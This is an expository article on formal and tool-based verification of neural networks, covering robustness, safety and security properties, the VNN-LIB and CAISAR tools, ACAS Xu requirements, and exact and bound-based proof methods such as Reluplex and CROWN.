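# Formal and tool-based methods for validating the robustness, transparency, safety and security of AI systems

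## Four properties, and three kinds of answer a tool can give

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2021) define validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Long-established methods for validating ordinary software do not always work for AI, because a neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote line by line. Two kinds of tool help to fill this gap. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does so. Test tools run the system, often many thousands of times, and record where it fails. Engineers apply both to systems as different as aircraft collision avoidance and language-model agents, mainly to assess four properties: robustness, transparency, safety and security.

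There are many lists of desirable properties for AI systems. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten literature reviews of AI ethics guidelines. Eight of the reviews name transparency among the main principles. Papademas and colleagues object that the guidelines take a broad view but offer no way to measure anything, while each technical tool measures only one aspect.

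### The four properties

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute NIST is revising, refers to "a variety of circumstances", while ISO/IEC refers to "any circumstances". No real system could meet the ISO/IEC definition literally, so somebody has to list the circumstances that count. A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) separates those inside the intended domain from those outside it. For a speech recogniser meant for the German of Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it.

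Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which needs a supervising driver, relies on cameras alone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect that camera performance had degraded, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a further stage of inquiry and not a finding of defect.

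Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs. NIST distinguishes it from two related properties. Transparency concerns what happened, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did and what the decision means to the user. The Tesla crashes also show a failure of transparency. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ask how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal crash records. Tesla also told the regulator, NHTSA, that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In both cases, the records around the system are opaque. NIST's definition covers this kind of opacity as well as that of a network whose inner workings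 nobody can follow.

Safety means that the system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A system can therefore be unsafe without hurting anyone. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this began after a software release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes computed that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, and moving out of the way took precedence over waiting. The sensors worked throughout, and there were no collisions.

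Security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability from unauthorised access and use. For AI, common concerns include corrupted training data, model theft and inputs that attackers design to cause errors. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project a false speed-limit sign onto a building. According to Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, a Mobileye 630 Pro driver-assistance unit in a passing Renault then displayed a limit of 90 km/h instead of 30. The consequences were small because the unit only informs the driver and cannot accelerate the car.

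When such a camera is connected to the cruise control, a single failure can involve several properties. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that researchers at the security firm McAfee put a small sticker on a 35 mph sign, which the camera then read as 85, and two Tesla models from 2016 sped up. This was a robustness failure because a slight change to the input produced a wrong output. It was also a security problem because the change was deliberate, and a safety problem because the car accelerated. McAfee disclosed the result to Tesla and Mobileye in 2019, and Mobileye replied that more recent versions of its camera address the problem. The properties can also overlap without an attacker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect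 a flooded lane, which is an unusual condition that can end in loss of control.

It is harder to say how much altered signs threaten the cars now on sale. Research networks remain easy to fool. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, an August 2026 paper, four standard networks each classified photographs of a sign with two printed strips on it, taken from four distances. Only 6 of the 16 readings were correct, though the test used a single sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. One likely reason most attacks failed is that, outside the network, such a car keeps a detected sign in memory until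 it has passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign at every look. If an attack hides the sign from any one look with probability 0.9, and the car gets twenty independent looks, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A network can therefore fail a robustness check while the car that uses it still recognizes the sign, so testing the network alone does not show whether the car is robust.

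### A neural network as a function

For a proof, a neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple non-linear function. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel intensities, the last outputs are scores for the possible labels, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

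Two units are enough for an example:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Between 0 and 1 the second unit gives zero, so the output equals x. Above 1 both units grow at the same rate, so the output stays at 1. The network is a limiter, and its graph, like that of any ReLU network, consists of straight pieces because each unit is either off or passes its sum through unchanged. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these modes, which causes most of the difficulty of exact proof.

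### Three kinds of answer

*CAISAR* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2022) writes the general question as a formula: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. P describes the inputs of interest and Q the acceptable outputs. For the limiter, P might be "x lies between 0 and 2" and Q "the output is at most 1". For a classifier and one photograph of a car, P might cover every image that differs from the photograph by at most a small amount epsilon in each pixel (the perturbation set), and Q might require the label "car". This property is called local robustness.

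A proof supports the strongest conclusion, that no input in the stated set breaks the specification, including inputs that nobody has tested. It does not cover inputs even slightly outside the set, and it cannot show that the specification was the right one to check.

A statistical guarantee comes from random samples. Suppose that 100 randomly drawn inputs all pass. If the true failure rate were 3% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%. ISO/IEC (2023), in their standard on formal methods, distinguish this from the first kind of answer, because statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but only formal analysis can prove it. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. The ISO/IEC draft standard gives the example of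 a speech recogniser whose intended users are half men and half women. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, the observed performance can differ even though the network has not changed.

The third kind of answer comes from a search for a counterexample, an input for which P holds and Q does not. One success settles the matter against the specification, and anybody can check it by running the network on that input. It is no guide to how common such inputs are. When the search finds nothing, one may conclude only that this search, with this budget, found nothing. A network of three units shows how little that can be worth:

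h(x) = ReLU(1000x − 499) − 2·ReLU(1000x − 500) + ReLU(1000x − 501)

For x between 0 and 1, the function's output is zero except in a narrow spike around x = 0.5, where it reaches 1. The specification is that the output never exceeds 0.5. This fails on 0.1% of the range, so 100 random samples miss the failure about nine times in ten. A search that follows the function's slope does no better from most starting points, because the function is flat there. If all 100 samples pass, the statistical claim that the failure rate is below 3% is still correct, since the actual rate is 0.1%.

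The yearly contest for network verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, has deliberately included this kind of trap in a set of problems called SoundnessBench. According to the contest's 2025 report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every problem in the set has a counterexample, and some of the counterexamples are hard for the standard slope-following search to find. A program that reports a proof on any of these problems probably has a bug.

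### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. The limiter shows the difference. To prove that its output is at most 1 for x between 0 and 2, one can bound each unit separately over the whole range, or first split the range:

Over the whole range, ReLU(x) ≤ 2 and ReLU(x − 1) ≥ 0, so f(x) ≤ 2, which does not settle whether the property holds. If the range is split at 1, f(x) = x ≤ 1 on the left and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1 on the right, which proves the property.

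Both lines are sound, since neither asserts anything false. The first method is incomplete because its bound is too loose to prove a property that is true. *FAME*, a March 2026 paper on explaining the outputs of networks, describes this outcome as a "don't know" state. A method that keeps splitting until every unit is in a single mode on each piece is complete for ReLU networks, but the computation it needs can grow with those 2ⁿ combinations. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound.

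In safety work, a false proof is much worse than no answer, and the contest's scoring reflects that. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and −150 for a wrong result. The judges generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof, because the judges can check a counterexample by running it.

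### Verification, testing, certification and assurance

ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming in the same way that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Testing means running the system under specified conditions, then observing and evaluating the results. Neural network researchers use "verification" more narrowly to mean proof by a verifier, which is the sense to assume when a paper describes a network as verified. Certification is an authority's decision that a product meets a standard. For cars and aircraft, this decision draws on verification and validation but is separate from them. Assurance is the broader work of giving people justified confidence in a system, often through an assurance case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each step.

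The school-bus recall shows why the terms should be kept distinct. Waymo released its software fix in November 2025 after what NHTSA's report describes as successful validation. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo declared it fully deployed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents may have other causes, but a fix can pass its maker's checks without settling whether the cars now behave properly around school buses.

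### The early history

The field grew out of the discovery that a change too small to matter to a person can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. At first the changes were digital. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, credits Kurakin and colleagues with first demonstrating, using a mobile-phone camera, that the threat extends to the physical world. Soon afterwards, in the 2017 study *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier output the wrong sign the attackers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

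Attacks like these are counterexamples, and collecting more of them cannot prove that a network has none. Around 2017 several groups began trying to prove that none exist. Katz and colleagues, and separately Ehlers, expressed the question as a logical formula with arithmetic in it and used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether such a formula has a solution. Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers and can record whether a unit is on or off. The main drawback, according to *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper that traces this history, is that the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues showed this, and no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.

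Researchers wrote verifiers anyway. By 2022, Alberti and colleagues counted more than 20 tools that had been produced, upgraded or abandoned in less than five years. The tools used different input formats, and their performance varied widely from one problem to the next. The contest began in 2020, partly to make them comparable. Standards bodies published the overview in 2021 and the formal-methods standard in 2023, and ISO/IEC list the companion volume on statistical methods as still under development. The 2026 contest report includes thirteen tools, and in it Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

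## Writing requirements that a machine can check

Before a verifier can prove anything, somebody has to turn an engineer's sentence into a formula. For local robustness, with ε as the largest permitted change, this takes one line:

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Here f(x) is the label the network gives x, and the double bars usually stand for the largest change to any single number in the input. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that research has concentrated on this property because it still makes sense for images and text, where the right behaviour often cannot be fully described.

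The formula does not specify how large ε should be. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked five arbitrarily chosen inputs of one small network. For one input, a change of at most 0.05 altered the network's answer, while for another, no change up to 0.1 did. They expect engineers will have to set acceptable thresholds individually.

### A requirement for an aircraft

That network came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises on horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 prototype networks can replace the table and needs less than 3 MB.

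Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units, with 13,305 weights and constants in total, which is tiny by present standards. Because the inputs are few and have a physical meaning, ACAS Xu has become the field's usual test case.

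Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for it. According to the first, if the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. In numbers:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1145 ft/s and intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s, then score ≤ 1500

The distance is about 17 km, and the aim is to avoid needless alarms. The formula is weaker than that aim, because a score below 1500 does not guarantee that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. It also concerns only a single answer. Bak and Tran (2022) call such properties open-loop and note that most work on ACAS Xu checks only these, although what ultimately matters is whether the aircraft collide at any point in the flight.

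The second property requires that, under the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies. The networks strongly favour the advice they gave last, even when the intruder is far away. Further analysis showed that this behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. A counterexample to the eighth property, however, confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the requirement, so a person has to decide which of the two to correct.

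### Two files and a reversed question

To check the first property, an engineer gives the verifier two files. One holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that the main machine-learning frameworks support. An ONNX file describes a graph whose nodes are operations on arrays of numbers and whose edges show where each result goes next. ONNX defines 193 operations. A network like those of ACAS Xu needs only two of them, repeated layer by layer:

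input (5 numbers) → Gemm → Relu → Gemm → Relu → … → Gemm → output (5 scores)

Gemm computes the weighted sums of a layer, and Relu applies the ReLU function to them.

The other file holds the specification in VNN-LIB, the language of the yearly verifier contest. In version 2.0, without the line for the version number and with long decimals rounded, the first property looks like this:

```
(declare-network acas
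  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.6)  (<= X[0,0] 0.6798577687))) ; distance
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.5) (<= X[0,1] 0.5)))          ; angle
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] -0.5) (<= X[0,2] 0.5)))          ; heading
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.45) (<= X[0,3] 0.5)))          ; own speed
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] -0.5) (<= X[0,4] -0.45)))        ; intruder speed
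(assert (> Y[0,0] 3.9911256459))                         ; score
```

The first five assertions describe the inputs of interest. The sixth states that the score is above the threshold, which is the opposite of what the engineer wants. The file therefore describes a violation, and the verifier searches for an input that makes all six assertions true. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and the input is a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, which proves the property. An engineer who wrote the desired condition in the last line by mistake would probably get "satisfiable" and learn only that at least one input meets that condition.

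Most tools adopted the first version of VNN-LIB. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), that version had no formal grammar, so tools implemented incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network per query, and engineers could not state whether the verifier should treat numbers as exact or as the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the successor in December 2025. The word "real" in the listing above explicitly allows the verifier to calculate with exact numbers, which "float32" would not, but the result may then fail to hold for the program that runs.

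ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 is preparing one for a subset of ONNX but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by stating exactly what information VNN-LIB requires about a network format and leaving the details to a separate definition for each ONNX version.

### The embedding gap

None of the thresholds in the listing appears in the engineer's requirement. The developers of ACAS Xu rescaled all the inputs for training by subtracting a central value and dividing by a range. For the aircraft's own speed this gives

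(1145 − 650) / 1100 = 0.45

CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, gives the other converted values: 55,947.691 ft becomes 0.6, the intruder's 60 ft/s becomes −0.45, and the score of 1500 becomes about 3.991. Other software rescales the values before the network runs, and neither file records the rescaling. Researchers call this the embedding gap. The expert writes distances and speeds, but the verifier checks a statement about normalised numbers, with no formal link between the two.

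A small conversion error can leave part of a requirement unchecked. Suppose somebody converts the aircraft's own speed with the constants for the intruder's speed, 600 and 1200. The lower bound becomes 0.454 instead of 0.45, so it corresponds to 1149.6 ft/s instead of 1145 ft/s. The verifier would then correctly prove a property that leaves out all speeds between these two values, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

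Translation can also add conditions that are not in the original requirement. The expert set no upper limit on the distance, but the file stops at 0.6798577687, which is 60,760 ft, so "distant" now means a band less than a mile wide. The limit is sensible if the networks never have to handle larger distances, but somebody who reads only the sentence would think the proof covers much more.

### CAISAR

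CEA-List, a French public research institute, develops CAISAR, an open-source platform that lets an engineer write the property in feet and does the conversion automatically. CAISAR's users include groups at the Technical University of Dortmund and the University of Edinburgh.

The engineer first writes the specification in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established program-verification platform. For the first ACAS Xu property, a short program normalises the five inputs, applies the network, selects the score for "clear of conflict" and converts it back to the original scale. The precondition is that the intruder is distant and slow, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1500, both expressed in the original units. The rescaling is now part of the specification, so a reviewer can check it.

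CAISAR then converts the network into its intermediate representation, a graph much like ONNX in which every node also records the shape and type of its data. It converts support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same representation.

Most verifiers accept only simple bounds on inputs and outputs, so CAISAR next turns the specification's arithmetic into extra nodes of the graph, with subtraction and division before the network and multiplication and addition after it. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks a challenge to overcome* describes the general idea as moving part of the specification into the program. The enlarged network takes inputs in feet and feet per second, so the query can use the expert's own numbers.

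Finally, CAISAR translates the query for one or more of nine verification tools, including winners of the yearly contest, and reports the results in a common form. Sometimes it has to split the query first. The third ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is approaching head-on, so at least one of four other scores must be as low or lower. The verifier Marabou does not support such "at least one" conditions, so CAISAR splits the query into parts that Marabou can handle. Even then, Marabou proved the property for one network but reached its ten-minute limit on another, while a second tool, nnenum, proved it for both.

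Experiments by Alberti and colleagues show that the conversion can slow verification or prevent it from finishing. On the first property in normalised numbers, nnenum took about 4 seconds, PyRAT 8 seconds, and maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, under 6. In physical units, nnenum still took about 4 seconds, but PyRAT took a little over 10 and maraboupy timed out. Of all ten properties, PyRAT proved six in normalised numbers and only two in physical units.

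The tools also contradicted each other. When the properties were stated in physical units, maraboupy reported counterexamples to the fourth, fifth and ninth properties, where none should exist. Rounding may be the cause, because CAISAR writes its numbers in double precision and the networks calculate in single precision, but Alberti and colleagues leave the question open. On the tenth property, maraboupy reported a counterexample and nnenum reported a proof, a conflict that an engineer using only one of the tools would not have noticed.

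### Requirements that compare two answers

Many useful requirements concern a pair of inputs or a pair of networks. In the table, f and g are networks, and each requirement applies to all inputs that meet the condition in the middle column.

| Property | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | x and x′ differ by at most δ | each score in f(x) is within ε of the same score in f(x′) |
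| Monotonicity | x′ is x with one feature, such as income, increased | f(x′) ≥ f(x) |
| Fairness | x and x′ differ only in a sensitive feature | f(x′) = f(x) |
| Agreement | x lies in the intended domain | f(x) and g(x) differ by at most δ |

Global robustness requires similar scores instead of equal labels because every classifier must change its label somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. The limiter from the previous section passes with ε equal to δ because its output never changes faster than its input. The network with the narrow spike fails because its output climbs from 0 to 1 while the input moves by 0.001. Alberti and colleagues added global robustness to CAISAR in version 5.0, released on 19 December 2025, along with an option that trades precision for speed in all supported provers.

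The table takes its definition of fairness from *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), where a network is fair if sensitive features do not affect how it assigns credit or jobs. The formula is easy to check, but a network can satisfy it while relying on a postcode that largely reveals ethnicity. Agreement matters when engineers compress a network to run on small hardware and want to know that its answers have hardly changed.

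All four properties need two networks, or two copies of one network, in the same query. VNN-LIB 2.0 uses "equal-to" to declare a second copy and "isomorphic-to" to declare a network with the same structure but different weights. A verifier can then reuse results about one copy for the other. The workaround for tools limited to a single network is to merge the graphs into one, as CAISAR does. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents this reuse and that the merged file is no longer the one engineers deploy.

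Tools cannot always prove such a property, even when it can be written down. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units instead of 300, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. When Alberti and colleagues tested whether two networks agree to within 0.125 on all inputs, every tool timed out. They also tested a chain in which one network's output is the next one's input. Within an hour, maraboupy reported that the property did not hold, while nnenum and PyRAT reached no answer.

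Such properties are still useful for testing when proof fails. For example, if an encounter is mirrored from left to right, the advice should be mirrored too. In an earlier experiment, Alberti and colleagues tested this on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and found that the answers matched in 89.7% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the previous advisory.

### From requirements documents to tests

In most projects, requirements and tests are in separate documents, and people maintain the links between them by hand. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, VNVSPEC, that stores each requirement as a record with an identifier, a verification method and acceptance criteria. In the paper's example, the top-level requirement for a medical image service forbids a diagnosis when image quality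 is outside the intended range. An engineer refines this into a measurable rule, that the input gate rejects images with a blur score above 0.35, and links the rule to tests.

A proof can serve as evidence in the same structure. If a verifier shows that the score of every blurred test image stays above 0.35 under small changes to the pixels, the framework records a pass and marks it as a formal proof. If the verifier's bounds are too loose to show whether this holds, the framework records "inconclusive" and the requirement stays visibly open.

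The framework also checks wording. To test this, Arief and colleagues inserted defects into 36 of their own requirements. The checker caught all 36 escape clauses, such as "where possible", but missed all 36 cases where a second condition had been added to the sentence. They acknowledge that a precise requirement can still be wrong, and their own example may be. It measures blur by the variance of the Laplacian, which in its usual form is higher for sharper images. Unless the score is inverted, a gate that applied the rule as written would reject the good images.

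Several groups now use language models to write the formal statements. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) translates a sentence into a formal specification and then into assertions in C code. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) adds a filter that removes requirements that could not be verified against any model of the system, and reports that it works reliably in three scenarios.

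Checking that a formula means the same as the original sentence is much harder. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, which expresses the order of events, and was evaluated on more than 200,000 requirements. A solver confirmed that 86% of the outputs were satisfiable, meaning that some sequence of events could make them true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation. A satisfiable formula can still be a poor translation, as when "the car stops before the crossing" becomes "the car eventually stops".

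A faulty program can still pass verification. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), the generated specification may be too weak, or the language model may have copied the program's error into it. A faithful specification must accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, so an engineer can test a specification on programs with known faults.

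### Why "is a pedestrian" resists a formula

Requirements for ACAS Xu are unusually easy to write because inputs such as distance and speed are already numbers. A camera network receives pixels, and no one knows how to write "this image shows a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. According to the lecture notes, if we could write such a definition, we would probably not need the network. "Is harmful" is even harder to define, because the same paragraph about a poison can be harmless in a detective novel and dangerous in an answer to a particular person, and people disagree about cases even with the full context.

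Local robustness avoids the need to define a pedestrian formally. A person labels one photograph, and the requirement is that the network's answer stay the same for every image within a set distance of it. This requirement is exact enough for a verifier to prove, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of labelled photographs. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, a proof of robustness confirms that it also misses the pedestrian in every image in that neighbourhood.

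Using a simulator is another way to avoid this problem, because the program that draws a street scene already has data on whether it contains a pedestrian. The specification can then refer to the pedestrian's position and size instead of to pixels. It covers only simulated scenes, so someone still has to argue that real streets look enough like them.

One can also derive requirements from a trained network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracts patterns of active and inactive units that lead to a particular output, and uses a verifier to prove that they always do. On an ACAS Xu network, one such pattern for "clear of conflict" helped break a larger proof into parts. The inferred properties describe what the network does, so an expert still has to judge whether it should do that.

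To specify "harmful" precisely, an engineer could use a second network as a judge and require that its harm score stay below a threshold for every output of the first network. CAISAR can express chained specifications of this kind, but current provers already struggle with small examples. Even a successful proof would only cover harm as the judge scores it, so any harmful text that the judge scores as harmless would satisfy the specification.

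## Proving a property of a trained network

Once a specification is in a form that a machine can check, a verifier has to find an input that violates it or show that no such input exists. A network with one input and two units is enough to follow the main methods:

m = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1

The output m is a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The network gives the correct label whenever m is positive, so the property to prove is m > 0.

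### Exact encodings

An exact method describes every unit without approximation. For an SMT solver, *Reluplex* writes y = ReLU(z) as an if-then-else expression in which y equals z if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The simplest solver then tries every combination of cases, of which there are four in the example.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x ≥ 0 | 0.6 |
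| on | off | −0.5 ≤ x < 0 | x + 0.6, so at least 0.1 |
| off | off | x < −0.5 | 0.1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The smallest possible margin is 0.1, which proves the property. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of these cases. It extends simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Each unit gets one variable for its sum and one for its output, and at first their values may not satisfy the ReLU function. The algorithm repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs to that unit keep failing, so many units never need a split. Even so, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest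 harmful change to one input of a network this size.

The other exact encoding turns the network into a mixed-integer program. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a unit with four inequalities and a switch a, which is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Here l and u are lower and upper bounds on the sum z, computed beforehand, with l < 0 < u. If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. For the second unit of the example, z is x, l is −1 and u is 1, so the last two inequalities become y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. An optimiser that minimises m under these constraints returns 0.1.

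A unit is always on if l is at least 0 and always off if u is at most 0. A linear formula describes these stable units exactly. Only unstable units, whose sum can have either sign, need a binary variable (*SART*, 2026).

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Searching for a counterexample seems to belong to NP, since a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

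For the second half, Katz and colleagues translate a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. The problem is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 otherwise. The network evaluates n clauses this way and adds the results, and the verifier looks for an input that makes the total n. Any such input solves the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

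The argument works only if each input is 0 or 1, or very close to one of them, but a network also accepts values in between. The condition that *Reluplex* adds to exclude those values does not work as printed. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, which x = 0.5 satisfies because both terms are then zero. Replacing it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 fixes the problem, because among values from 0 to 1, only 0 and 1 satisfy that equation.

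An earlier proof that the problem is in NP was also incomplete. An input is a list of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, so the proof must show that if any counterexample exists, a reasonably short one does too. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing bound on length. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. These worst-case results do not show how hard the problem is for the networks engineers actually train.

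### Interval bounds

The cheapest alternative gives up exactness and computes limits for each unit in turn. Suppose a unit's inputs have midpoints c₁, c₂, … and half-widths r₁, r₂, …. The midpoint of its sum is then w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b, and the half-width is |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. For the example:

x + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so ReLU(x + 0.5) lies in [0, 1.5]

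x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]

m ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9

This is correct but useless, since the true minimum is 0.1. The calculation combines the lowest value of the first unit, which occurs when x is at most −0.5, with the highest value of the second, which occurs at x = 1, but no single input produces both. Interval bounds do not account for the shared input, and in a deep network this kind of error builds up from layer to layer.

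### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the connection to the input. It encloses every unstable unit between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the range from l to u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

To bound m from below, CROWN takes the lower line for a unit that enters with a plus sign and the upper line for a unit that enters with a minus sign. In the example the first unit becomes α(x + 0.5). The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so it becomes 0.5(x + 1). Together they give

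m ≥ α(x + 0.5) − 0.5(x + 1) + 0.1 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.4

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its minimum is at one end of the range. CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the line and the graph. For the first unit, u is 1.5 and l is −0.5, so the slope is 1. The bound becomes m ≥ 0.5x + 0.1, which has its minimum of −0.4 at x = −1.

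In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces the units of the last hidden layer with lines, writes those units' input sums in terms of the previous layer's units, replaces those units too, and continues until only the inputs remain. This requires l and u for every unit it replaces, which it computes by treating each unit in turn as the output.

Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to find the largest change to an image that they could guarantee would not alter its label. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the guaranteed change to each pixel value averaged 0.00169, compared with 0.00134 for an earlier method that had to give both lines the same slope. CROWN handled networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. It also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords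 as the lines.

### Optimised slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes to improve the bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this in *Fast and Complete* by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. The method is called α-CROWN.

In the example, the minimum is at x = −1 for slopes above 0.5 and at x = 1 for slopes below it:

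for α ≥ 0.5: m ≥ 0.1 − 0.5α

for α ≤ 0.5: m ≥ 1.5α − 0.9

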